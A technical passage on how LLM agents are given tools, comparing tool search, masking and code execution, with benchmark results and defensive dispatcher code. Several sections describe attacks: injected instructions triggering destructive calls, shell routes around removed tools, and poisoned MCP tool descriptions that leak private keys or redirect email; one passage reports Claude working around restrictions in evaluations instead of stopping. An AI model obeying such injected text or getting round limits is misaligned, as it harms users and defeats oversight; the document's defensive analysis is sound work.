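An injected instruction that names `delete_branch` and its arguments could make the model write the call without searching first. A dispatcher that checks only whether the tool is registered would then delete the branch.

A developer can collect the names of the tools that the model has seen so far and refuse all others:

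```python
def exposed_tools(tools, blocks):
    names = {t["name"] for t in tools
             if not t.get("defer_loading")}
    for block in blocks:
        if block["type"] == "tool_search_tool_result":
            content = block["content"]
            for ref in content.get("tool_references", []):
                names.add(ref["tool_name"])
    return names
```

The `blocks` must include the current response, because it can contain both a search and the call that follows it. This check stops calls that skip the search, but an injected instruction could tell the model to search for `delete_branch` first. The model can load any deferred tool by searching for it, so a developer should treat all the tools in the request as available to the model. To prevent the model from using a tool, the developer has to leave it out of the request and the dispatcher, or refuse the call.

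Hermes follows this reasoning. Its model normally runs deferred tools through a general-purpose tool called `tool_call`. If the model calls a deferred tool by its own name instead, Hermes still runs it, after the same approval prompts and other checks. But the model can't find or call any tool outside the toolsets that the user or developer has granted to the session, even through `tool_call`.

Claude Code also separates permission to call a tool from exposure of its definition. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, when a user adds a rule that denies a whole tool while tool search is active, the definitions in the request stay the same but Claude can no longer call the tool. AgentScope 1.x did the reverse, removing the schema but leaving the function callable. Claude Code checks narrower rules, such as one that forbids the shell command `rm`, when Claude attempts the call.

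In Plan Mode, Claude Code explores a project and proposes changes without making them. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) explains that the file-editing tools stay in the list, with a message instructing the model not to use them. Removing the tools would invalidate the cache. But the model can ignore the message or follow an injected one that contradicts it, so the message alone can't guarantee that no files change.

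Masking gives a stronger guarantee during generation, since the model can't write the forbidden name. Ji describes no further check in Manus's dispatcher. A forbidden call could still reach the dispatcher if the state machine had a bug, another part of the system used the model without the mask, or code written by the model could call tools directly. The same applies to `allowed_tools`, since OpenAI's sample dispatcher would run any function it supports, even if the setting didn't allow it in that turn.

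A developer who uses masking or `allowed_tools` already has a list of permitted tools for each turn, and the dispatcher can check each call against it. The program should save this list before the model starts generating. If it looked up the state again after generation, a message that arrived in the meantime could have changed it, and the dispatcher would check the call against a different list from the one that limited the model.

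## Experiments on the number of tools exposed

Developers often justify tool groups and tool search by claiming that an agent does better when it sees fewer tools. Early experiments on small or older models support this. With some newer models, adding hundreds of unrelated tools lowers task success by only a few percentage points, though it uses far more tokens. Leaving out a tool that the task needs lowers success much more, so a shorter list helps only if the selection method rarely leaves out needed tools.

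### Early tests on weaker models

In *Less is More* (2024), which the AgentScope paper cites, Paramanayakam, Karatzas and colleagues tested models small enough to run on a device instead of in a data center. Most had seven or eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and ran in compressed versions that store those numbers less precisely. The models were tested on 230 queries from each of two benchmarks. BFCL supplied 51 functions, and its queries mostly needed single calls. GeoEngine supplied 46 geographic tools that the model had to call in sequence.

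The Less-is-More method first prompts the model to describe the tools it would need, without showing it any. A program then finds the real tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the model's descriptions and exposes only those. If nothing matches well or the call fails, the model gets the full list.

Most of the models improved when Less-is-More shortened the tool list. On BFCL, Hermes 2 Pro rose to a success rate of about 71% and Qwen2 7B to 68%, both well above their results with every tool loaded, but Mistral 8B did not improve. Compression also lowered success rates substantially. With every tool loaded, uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 63% of BFCL queries, while its compressed versions succeeded on 20% to 44%. Less-is-More reached only 44.2% with compressed Llama, so shortening the list did not make up for the compression. The study is therefore weak evidence about the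 much larger models that most cloud services run.

In *RAG-MCP*, Gan and Sun (2025) tested a larger model, Alibaba's qwen-max, on web-search tasks. When the prompt described all the candidate MCP servers, the model chose the right one in 13.62% of trials. Filtering the candidates by keyword raised this to 18.20%, and using semantic search to pick a single server in advance raised it to 43.13%.

Gan and Sun don't state how many servers the model was given in the condition that produced the 13.62% result. They also describe 20 trials per method, which could only produce multiples of 5%, so the percentages must come from a different count. In a separate stress test, the success rate was above 90% with fewer than about 30 candidates, and most trials failed with more than about 100.

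### Longer lists on newer models

*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added up to 1,500 tools from real MCP servers to an agent's catalog. The agent worked on 150 ordinary tasks in customer management, finance and travel, and a program checked each result. The extra tools served only as distractions, since a language model had screened out servers related to the task and calling an extra tool only returned an error.

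The agent reached its tools through one of seven gateways. Four exposed the full list, and three gave the model meta tools for finding what it needed. These are the average success rates:

| Model and agent program | Full list, no extra tools | Full list, 1,500 extra | Discovery, no extra tools | Discovery, 1,500 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 42.0% |
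| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 86.7% | 80.7% | 71.8% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 87.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% | 85.6% |

In the same agent program, a long tool list lowered GPT-5.1's score by 10.0 points and the newer GPT-5.4's by 3.9. Most of the loss came from adding the last thousand tools. With 500 extra tools, GPT-5.1 lost 0.3 points in the OpenAI program and GPT-5.4 lost none.

GPT-5.1 performed better with 1,500 unneeded tools in its context than with a gateway that required it to search for the tools it needed. With one discovery gateway, its success rate was 23.3%, because it failed to follow the search steps and called tools that didn't exist. Discovery had a higher success rate only with GPT-5.4 and a very long tool list, by 2.3 percentage points. This difference could be due to chance, since Zheng and colleagues ran each task once per setting, and GPT-5.4's success rate varied from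 78.0% to 87.3% among the four gateways that exposed the same 1,500 extra tools.

Other tests that compare models on the same tasks had similar results. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gradually added distracting tools to a simulated office until the list passed 300. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got markedly worse, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 held up well. In *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), four models worked from a list of 100 synthetic tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 completed all of them. In Anthropic's own figures, given earlier, tool search also helped the newer model less.

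Extra tools therefore reduce task success less than they used to, at least when they are unrelated to the task, but they still add as many tokens. With GPT-5.4, adding the extra tools raised token use per turn from 8,300 to 233,300 for the full-list gateways, but only from 9,100 to 12,600 for the discovery gateways. Without extra tools, full lists were faster, at 21 seconds per task against 30, because the model didn't use turns to search. With 1,500 extra tools, they were slower, at 64 seconds against 39.

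### A missing tool or a wrong choice

An agent can fail because it never saw a tool it needed, or because it saw the tool and chose or used it wrongly. The chance of success is roughly a product of two factors:

```text
P(success) = P(all needed tools are exposed)
           × P(success, given that they are exposed)
```

The formula leaves out runs where the agent finds a way around a missing tool. Shortening the list usually raises the second factor and lowers the first, so a study that measures only one of them can't show whether the agent improved overall.

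*Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) tested an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 on 60 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps with 456 functions. For each task, a trained selector called COLT picked 16 functions for the agent.

| Were all the needed functions among the 16? | Tasks | Successes with the 16 | Successes with exactly the needed functions |
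|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| No | 39 | 2 | 26 |
| All tasks | 60 | 23 | 46 |

The agent had the functions it needed for 21 of the 60 tasks (35%) and completed all 21. It completed two more through workarounds, bringing the total to 38%. The tasks with missing functions may have been harder, but that explains only part of the gap, because the agent completed two-thirds of them once it had the right functions.

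In half of the 60 runs with COLT's selection, the agent also tried to call a function that wasn't exposed, so this can happen without an attacker prompting the model. AppWorld refused these calls, but AgentScope 1.x would have run them if the functions were registered.

Li and colleagues found that a short list could be much worse than a long one. They compared a full list of over 300 tools with lists chosen by a search on the user's request, and with a search tool that the model could use repeatedly:

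| Tools exposed | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| 60, from one search | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| 30, from one search | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| Found by repeated search | 36.9% | 25.5% |

The 47 tasks were deliberately hard. To send a message, for example, the agent might first have to speed up the network connection, look up the recipient's ID and unblock the contact. A search for tools that send messages is unlikely to return one for network settings. The hardest tasks used more than 30 different tools, so a list of 30 couldn't include them all. The search also used a small, old model to compare meanings, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

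With requests that need only one tool, the two factors are closer in size. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, ranked 370 functions by keyword for each of 120 requests, showed the top of the ranking to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made it pick one:

| Functions shown | Right one among them | Claude picks it when shown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
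| 2.2 on average, set by a learned rule | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Claude chose less accurately from five functions than from two, but the five included the right function more often, and showing five gave the best overall result. Repantis and colleagues emphasize the 23 requests for which the right function ranked second to fifth. On these, Claude picked the right function 76.8% of the time when the learned rule included it, against 60.9% with the fixed list of five. But the rule included it for only 62.3% of these requests. Multiplying the rule's two rates gives an overall success rate of 48%, which is still below the 60.9% for the fixed list.

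Babu and Iyer compared several ways of shortening a list of 100 tools. With all 100 shown, the four models completed 83% of tasks on average. Showing only the ten best keyword matches lowered this to 72%, and showing five lowered it to 61%. Another filter selected the next tool using the task's goal and a hand-written record of what each tool requires and produces. With only that tool shown at each step, the models completed 99% of tasks. The filter did most of the planning, so the models only had to fill in the arguments. The result is a useful upper limit, but few real catalogs include such records.

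### Five tools at 90% each

Suppose a task needs five tools and a selector finds each one 90% of the time. If the five searches are independent, the agent gets all five in

```text
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59
```

or 59% of runs. Even an agent that never misused a tool would fail about four times in ten, unless it found a workaround.

Real searches are not independent. If each of five tools is found in 90% of runs, the full set may be found in anywhere from 50% to 90% of them. The figure is 90% if the misses all fall in the same runs, and 50% if no run has more than one miss. Misses tend to cluster because the searches in a run share a request and a catalog. For example, unusual jargon in the request may cause all five searches to fail. Limiting the list to a fixed number of tools has the opposite effect, since a tool that takes a place may displace another.

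Zhang's results suggest that clustering is the stronger effect in AppWorld. Across all 345 requests, the 16 functions COLT returned included an average of 70.2% of those needed, and the median request needed six. If COLT found each function independently at that rate, it would find all six 12% of the time, but it found every needed function for 32.8% of requests. The comparison is rough because some of the difference comes from requests that needed only two or three functions.

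An agent that can search again has a better chance, but how much better depends on why the first search failed:

| Second search for each missed tool | Chance of finding each tool | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| Succeeds 90% of the time | 99% | 95% |
| Succeeds 90% of the time for half of the misses, never for the rest | 94.5% | 75% |

In the last row, some tools in the catalog have such poor descriptions that no sensible query returns them. The agent also has to detect that it is missing a tool, which is hard if nothing in its context indicates that the tool exists.

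In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) tested this on their own product at Arcade, a company that runs tools for business agents. OpenAI's Codex, running gpt-5.6-luna, carried out workflows across services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Codex could describe several steps in one search call, which returned five tools for each step. The first call found every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions (93%). Matching that rate on a workflow with five independent steps would require a success rate of about 98.6% per step.

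The first calls missed 24 required tools. Only one of these misses was a ranking mistake. The agent found another ten tools later, when it searched for a step it hadn't asked about at first, and it never found the other 13. Partee and colleagues conclude that most misses came from how the agent divided up the task, so a better ranking would not have fixed them.

The sessions used a catalog of only 100 tools, which makes searching easier. On ToolRet, a benchmark with 44,453 tools, the same product put every needed tool in its top ten for 45.2% of queries. In Zhang's analysis of ToolRet, five other retrieval methods found every needed tool for 58% to 67% of requests that needed one tool, but for only 8% to 17% of those that needed four or more. A selector's score on single tools is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on tasks that need several. This applies to the 97.1% that *Semantic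 Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports for three tools shown out of 121.

In Zhang's tests on AppWorld, finding complete sets of tools took either training data or time. COLT needed 90 labelled example requests. AnyTool, which has a language model browse the catalog app by app, needed no examples and found the full set almost as often as COLT, but it made a median of 31 model calls and took about five minutes per request. Every untrained method that made at most one model call found the full set for less than 10% of requests.

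Partee and colleagues also compared search with a fixed list of the same 100 tools. Codex completed 276 of 327 sessions with search and 273 with the list. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5, completed 74 of 81 with search and 76 with the list. Cutting the visible tools from 100 to a handful made no real difference to task completion.

Tool search cut the bill by 5.5% with Codex, which could be chance, and by 21.8% with Claude Code, although in those runs the product also kept large tool results out of the conversation. Codex workflows that searched once used 28% less input than with the fixed list, but those that searched three times used 32% more. For short jobs on catalogs of 8 to 37 tools, search increased input by 22%. In Arcade's cost model, search breaks even at about 25 to 28 tools, which fits OpenAI's suggestion to start a turn with fewer than 20.

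### How descriptions affect the result

The 2026 experiments support Anthropic's emphasis on detailed descriptions only indirectly, because they compare ways of selecting tools rather than different descriptions of the same tool.

Repantis and colleagues used one collection of tools whose names shared few words with the requests. For example, the right tool for a question about time dilation was `reflect_notes`. Keyword search ranked the right tool first for 33% of requests, and search by meaning for 60%. The learned rule for setting the length of the list therefore showed about 81 of 100 candidates with keyword search and about two with search by meaning. Adding likely search words to the descriptions should narrow the gap between the two search methods.

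Descriptions can also omit information that a selector needs. Zhang collected 257 tools from the 28 real MCP servers used in the benchmark *MCP-Bench* (2025), and none of them declared what its output looks like. One of Zhang's selectors links tools by matching the output of one to the input of another, as when a search returns the ID that an edit requires, so it could form no links on these servers. Babu and Iyer's filter had this output information for every tool, which helps to explain its 99% result.

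A single wrong entry in a schema can disable a tool. In AnyTool's published code, the schema of one internal function declared a list parameter as `null`, which means "no value", so the model returned nothing. The method worked only after Zhang changed the type to a list.

### Length, similarity or tokens

Adding a tool to the list gives the model one more option, lengthens the prompt, and may introduce a tool that resembles one the task needs. In GatewayBench the number of tools and the number of tokens rose together, so the 3.9-point loss could come from either. Similarity between tools played little part because Zheng and colleagues had removed related tools. A company's real catalog, however, may contain similar tools, such as three for finding a customer.

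Several results suggest that similarity among tools harms selection more than their number does. In *ToolDreamer* (2025), which drew the extra tools at random, GPT-4.1 performed about equally well with 10 and with 128 tools. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong function 12.9% of the time from a list of only five, because a keyword ranking fills the list with near-duplicates. The benchmark's functions include both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, and it accepts only one answer, so some of the "wrong" choices might have worked. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) also identifies confusable options as the main cause of selection errors, though for skills rather than tools.

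Similarity between tools may also explain a result that doesn't fit the trend. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model that saw every tool chose the right one 92.4% of the time from 15 tools but 78.2% of the time from 640. The tools came from ToolBench, a large collection of web services, many of which do nearly the same job.

An experiment could separate the effects of schema length and tool similarity by changing one at a time. To test length, a researcher could pad 50 schemas with neutral text until they used as many tokens as 500 unpadded ones. To test similarity, the researcher could keep 50 schemas at the same length and replace unrelated tools with near-duplicates. Comparing a search tool with a full list doesn't isolate either effect, because search also adds turns and moves the chosen schemas later in the context.

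Until someone runs such tests, a developer with limited time should probably start by merging or renaming overlapping tools. For the agent that works on `acme/shop`, a second tool for deleting branches is likely to cause more mistakes than twenty tools for booking travel.

### Whole groups or single tools

AgentScope and GitHub switch whole groups of tools, while tool search loads individual tools. *Less is More* comes close to comparing the two approaches. Its program could expose either single tools or clusters of tools that tend to be useful together, which it derived from sample tasks. It scored both options by how closely they matched the meaning of the model's descriptions of the tools it needed, and always used the one that scored higher. Single tools scored higher on BFCL, where most requests need one call, and clusters scored higher on GeoEngine, where calls build on one another.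 These scores don't measure task success, and Paramanayakam and colleagues give no separate success rates for the two options.

Zhang compared methods that use the catalog's structure with methods that ignore it. The figures are the share of requests for which each method found every needed tool within its first 16:

| Method | AppWorld | MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Search all tools by meaning | 2.0% | 27.2% |
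| Choose servers, then up to three tools per need | 0% | 24.3% |
| Browse app by app with a language model (AnyTool) | 30.1% | 39.8% |

Choosing a server first gave no advantage, and AnyTool got better results but made dozens of model calls. However, all three methods return individual tools, whereas activating a group would expose every tool on a chosen server.

In 162 of AnyTool's 241 incomplete results on AppWorld, the main problem was that it had found the function the request named but not one that supplied its input. Activating a whole app as a group could help because it would include the app's login function, but it would also expose every other function in the app, including those that delete things. An experiment could compare the methods directly by running the same agent on the same tasks with each one and counting both the tasks completed and the destructive tools exposed.

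## Shell access and code execution

A shell is a program that runs text commands on a computer. An agent toolkit can expose it as one tool with a short schema, but through it the model can change files, start other programs and send requests over the network. Counting destructive tools would therefore miss most of what an agent can do with a shell. A code interpreter, which runs scripts the model writes, can do much the same. In the sample toolkit of AgentScope's guide to Python tools, a shell is in the "basic" group, which is always active.

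Hiding a tool from an agent that has a shell may not stop the agent from doing what the tool did. Even if the dispatcher refuses calls to the hidden tool, the model may be able to do the same job with shell calls that the dispatcher allows. The agent's limits then depend on which files, networks and credentials the shell can reach.

### Writing an issue without the issue tool

Suppose an agent sorts bug reports for `acme/shop`, and its developer doesn't want it to open new issues. The developer removes `create_issue` from the toolkit, which hides the tool from the model and stops the dispatcher from running it. The agent keeps a shell for running the project's tests. The tests download private code from the code host, so the machine has a network connection and a token the shell can read.

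The agent can still open an issue. The code host accepts one from any program that sends a valid request with a suitable token, and the shell lets the model write and run such a program. Three conditions have to hold:

```text
can open an issue = can run code
                    AND can reach the code host
                    AND has a token that permits it
```

Removing any one of them blocks this route, but the agent keeps different powers in each case:

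| Removed | Can the agent open an issue? | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Anything else the token permits, such as deleting a branch |
| The shell | No, unless another tool runs code or sends web requests | Use its remaining tools |
| The network | No | Read and change local files, and repeat the token in its answer |
| The token | No, unless the shell can reach another credential | Send any file it can read to an outside server |

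Without the shell, the agent can't run the tests, and without network access, the tests can't download code. A filter that allows only the code host's address would let the tests run, but it would also let new issues through if they go to the same address. The best fix here is to replace the token with one that can read the code but not write issues.

A read-only token doesn't stop an agent with an open network connection from sending private code it has downloaded to an outside server, so the agent also needs a network limit. The developer also has to check the machine for other credentials, such as a saved password. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* describes a vault that stores users' tokens and a platform that adds them to each MCP connection. Tokens stored this way don't have to be on the machine where the shell runs.

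An agent may work around a restriction even when no attacker prompts it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude did this instead of stopping in most of the cases examined. Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

### Coding agents with little besides a shell

Removing a coding agent's editing tools barely affects its work if it keeps a shell. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 on 100 repairs to real software projects and 93 computation tasks. Each agent worked with its usual tools, with a shell and read-only browsing tools, and with a single tool that ran Python and shell commands. For each agent and type of task, pass rates differed by less than three percentage points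 across the three setups.

Most of Claude Code's file tools have close equivalents in standard shell commands. The exception is `Edit`, which replaces an exact piece of text and is awkward to imitate. Hiding `Edit` and `Write` therefore does not make an agent read-only if it still has unrestricted shell access.

Codex had no setting for switching off its patch tool, so Yang and colleagues restricted the tool with an instruction in the prompt. In the logs they checked, Codex changed files with the tool 344 times when the tool was allowed, and 7 and 4 times under the two restrictions. The instruction worked well enough for an experiment but, like the message in Claude Code's Plan Mode, it did not guarantee compliance.

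The choice of tools had more effect on cost. This table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two sets:

| Tasks | Agent | Change in cost | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 points |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% | +2.5 points |
| Software repairs | Claude Code | +14.4% | −1.7 points |
| Software repairs | Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 points |

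Only the 24.6% and 19.9% savings are clearly not due to chance. On repairs, Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, which made its output longer. Codex saved money by combining several operations in one script and printing less.

Specialised tools once mattered more to coding agents. Yang and colleagues found that purpose-built editing tools raised the score of SWE-agent, an early coding agent, by 10.7 points over a plain shell. A later version, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and only a shell, yet solves over 74% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. Some developers now prefer this style. In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) reports no longer using MCP with coding agents, finding command-line programs and code libraries more effective.

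### Tools as a code library

Other designs keep MCP but let the model reach its tools through code. In September 2025, Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, presented such a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The host fetches the schemas from an MCP server and turns each tool into a function in TypeScript, a programming language, with the tool's description as a comment. The model sees this library and a single tool that runs code. To close old issues, it might write:

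```typescript
const issues = await codemode.list_issues({ repo: "acme/shop" });
const old = issues.filter(i => i.updated < "2025-01-01");
for (const issue of old) {
  await codemode.close_issue({ repo: "acme/shop", number: issue.number });
}
console.log(`Closed ${old.length} issues`);
```

With ordinary tool calls, the model would read the whole list of issues and write a separate call for each issue it closed. Here it reads only the output of the last line. Varda and Pai also suggest that models handle code better because their training data contains millions of real programs but only artificial tool calls.

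The first version of Code Mode put the entire library in the model's context. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published that November, instead stores each tool as a file in a folder for its server. The model lists the folders and reads only the files it needs, which is a form of deferred loading. In Anthropic's example, this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000. Ordinary tool calls also use tokens to move data. Copying the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive to Salesforce could take an extra 50,000 tokens, because the text passes through the model twice.

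Cloudflare took the idea furthest in early 2026 with a server for its own API. Carey explains in a later article, also titled *Code Mode*, that the server has two tools, `search` and `execute`, which together give access to more than 2,500 API operations. The two schemas take about 1,000 tokens, while separate tools for every operation would take 1.17 million. In March, Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) announced a similar feature for gateways that combine several MCP servers. The model sees a single `code` tool, through which it can use all the servers' tools, however many there are.

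### Tests of scripts against ordinary calls

The companies' largest savings figures come from examples and from counting the tokens in schemas. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested agents in November 2026 on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. It compared a setup in which the model saw every schema with one in which the model could search for functions and run scripts that called them.

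| Model | Success, ordinary calls | Success, scripts | Tokens per task, ordinary calls | Tokens per task, scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

With scripts, the models used 70% to 90% fewer tokens, and two of the three clearly completed more tasks. Gemma's small gain could be chance. Some of the saving came from not loading every tool's schema, and tool search saves tokens in the same way. But when a small model chose the tools in advance and Qwen called them in the ordinary way, Qwen still used 15,099 tokens per task, more than three times as many as with scripts.

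Rai's results depended heavily on notes describing what each function returns. Without them, Gemma's success rate with scripts fell to 66.4% and Nemotron's to 16.0%, both well below their results with ordinary calls, while Qwen's barely changed. The model writes a script before seeing the results the script will process, so it must know or guess their format. This could be a problem on real servers like those Zhang examined, whose tools didn't declare their output. Rai wrote the notes by hand for simulated tools, and the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, so the gains may not carry over to other catalogs.

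*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, August 2026) covered more models but used an easier test. On 309 tasks from BFCL, scripts matched or beat ordinary calls for 11 of 14 models. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% with ordinary calls to 82.8% with scripts, while the much older GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0% because it often wrote line breaks incorrectly, which broke its scripts. Scripts also worked better for very large batches of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began leaving out ordinary calls when a task needed about 70 at once, but its scripts made all 100 in the largest test. The functions only recorded their arguments, so no model had to process a real result.

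Two other studies also found savings. In *E-Bench* (2026), adding a code tool sharply reduced MCP calls, often with better accuracy. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two GPT-4.1 models on tasks from MCP-Bench. Scripts used fewer tokens and turns with similar task quality, but did worse on some three-server tasks. In some of these, the model planned the whole script in advance and left out a necessary condition, a mistake it could have corrected if it had worked step by step.

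### What one approval covers

If the host asks the user to approve each tool call, the script above needs only one approval, even though it could close hundreds of issues. The user couldn't tell which ones from the code, because the script selects them from a list it hasn't fetched yet. A log of the model's tool calls would also contain only one entry for the script.

Labels are also less useful for a code tool. The same tool can run a script that only reads data or one that deletes it, so a host can't safely treat the tool as read-only. A filter that removes whole tools, like GitHub's read-only mode, would have to remove the code tool even though many of its uses are harmless.

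People also have fewer chances to step in when an agent runs code. Felendler and colleagues point out that a person can intervene between failed attempts with ordinary tool calls, while an agent that runs code may keep rewriting its script and trying again. The error messages it reads between attempts can come from an untrusted tool. Felendler and colleagues list 16 classes of attack on such agents and propose isolating the code, checking it before it runs and screening what it returns.

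Scripts have a security advantage because they can move data between tools without putting it in the model's context. An injected instruction in a document can't influence the model if the script copies the document without printing it. Anthropic also describes a host that replaces email addresses and other personal details with placeholders before the model sees them, then restores the real values when a script passes them to another tool. In a small trial by Rai, injected instructions succeeded in 9.3% of runs with scripts and 14.8% with ordinary calls, a difference that could be due to chance.

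### Checks at the library boundary

A host can restore separate approval and logging by keeping the real tools outside the sandbox. Each function in the model's library then only sends a request to a dispatcher, which checks it before acting:

```python
def call_from_script(name, arguments):
    log(name, arguments)
    if name not in allowed_in_scripts:
        raise PermissionError(name)
    if needs_approval(name, arguments):
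        if not user_approves(name, arguments):
            raise PermissionError(name)
    return functions[name](**arguments, token=BOT_TOKEN)
```

The script never gets the token, and the dispatcher receives each issue number before it closes anything. Code Mode works the same way. Every library call goes to a supervising program outside the sandbox, which adds the access token and forwards the call to the MCP server. Varda and Pai conclude that the model's code can't leak a key, which is true as long as no tool returns the key in its output.

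Claude has had a similar feature, programmatic tool calling, since November 2025. The developer lists each tool's permitted callers in its `allowed_callers` field. When a script calls a tool, the script pauses and the developer's program receives the call, with a `caller` field that identifies its origin. The program can log the call, check its arguments or refuse it. A developer could let scripts use `list_issues` but require the model to call `close_issue` directly, so that the host asks for approval each time. Anthropic reported that the feature reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297, a smaller saving than in its worked example.

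If the dispatcher asked for approval of every call in a long script, users would soon approve without reading. It could instead ask only after the script has closed ten issues, but those ten would stay closed even if the user refused. It is safer to use two scripts. The first returns a list of issues to close, and once the user approves the list, the dispatcher allows the second to close only those issues.

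### Closing the other exits

These checks work only if a script can't bypass the library. In Code Mode, the sandbox has no direct internet access, so the library is its only connection to outside services. Varda and Pai prefer this to filtering network traffic, because a filter may not correctly identify which requests a service needs. The sandbox in Cloudflare's API server also has no file system and no environment variables, which are settings where programs often store keys.

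The `execute` tool on that server can still send any kind of request to Cloudflare's API. The user therefore chooses the agent's permissions when connecting, and the server limits the token to those. Administrators should check these permissions to see what the agent can do, since the two tool names are the same whether the token can only read settings or can also delete a website's records.

Coding agents are harder to confine because they need files and often a network connection. Carey considers a shell much more exposed to attack than Cloudflare's sandbox. AgentScope's shell tool inspects the text of each command before running it. It allows commands it recognizes as read-only, such as `git status`, and asks the user about commands that match known destructive patterns or are too dynamic to analyze. But a command's text doesn't always show what it will do. If a user allows every command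 that starts with `npm run`, the agent can run any script defined in the project's files, which it may have edited itself. Limits on files, network access and credentials still apply when the inspection misses something.

Code that an agent keeps after a task needs its own check. Anthropic suggests that agents save working scripts as functions for later use. These functions extend what the agent can readily do but don't appear in the toolkit's table of tools. If an injected instruction influenced one of them, the harmful code could run again in a later task. A host can keep saved code in the same sandbox, behind the same dispatcher, and have a person review it before another task uses it.

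## Attacks through tool descriptions

A tool can cause harm without running. Its description enters the model's context along with the user's request, and the model may follow an instruction in that description even when the task doesn't involve the tool. Hiding the tool's schema prevents this. A dispatcher that refuses to run the tool doesn't, and neither does masking or OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting, because all three leave the description in the context.

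Whoever supplies a tool writes its name, its description and the notes on its parameters. With an MCP server, that may be another company or a stranger. An attacker can exploit this in three ways:

| Attack | What it changes | Must the attacker's tool run? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | How the model uses another, trusted tool | No |
| Description written to win selection | Which tool the model picks | Yes |
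| Change after approval | The text or program behind a name the user has approved | Only if the program is what changed |

An attacker can combine them, for example by poisoning a description only after the user has approved a harmless version.

### Misdirecting a trusted tool

The security company Invariant Labs named tool poisoning on April 1, 2025. The company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two tests on the code editor Cursor. In one, a malicious server offered an addition tool with extra instructions in its description. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read a private key for logging in to other computers and a settings file for other MCP servers, which often contains passwords. It sent both to the malicious server in an additional argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show the whole argument.

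In the other test, the agent was also connected to a trusted server that could send email. The description of the adding tool now contained a false rule about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a specific recipient, the agent sent the email to the attacker's address instead. The adding tool never ran, and the only trace was the recipient in the arguments of the call to the trusted email tool. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

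The developer had every reason to register and expose the email tool and let the dispatcher run it. To catch the attack, a host has to compare the arguments with what the user asked for:

```python
def may_send(call, user_message):
    allowed = contacts | addresses_in(user_message)
    return call["input"]["to"] in allowed
```

This rule blocks the redirected email but not an attack that changes the message's text. Showing the complete call before it runs lets a user who reads it catch both.

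Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested the attack on a larger scale, with 1,348 cases built from 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. In each case they added a poisoned tool to a server's list and gave the model an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that did what the attacker wanted. Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%, but it depended on what the description tried to achieve:

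| Aim of the poisoned description | Average success |
|---|---|
| Change an argument in a call the user's task needs | 46.7% |
| Replace the action the user asked for with a different one | 36.7% |
| Add a harmful call before a related action | 26.7% |

A changed argument may be harder for the model to recognize as an attack because the call itself matches the user's request.

The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable model, and 34.3% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. In most failed attacks, the model ignored the instruction. In another 18.9%, it called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues scored these as failures because such a call is easier to notice, but a real attacker could still have misused whatever the model sent to the tool.

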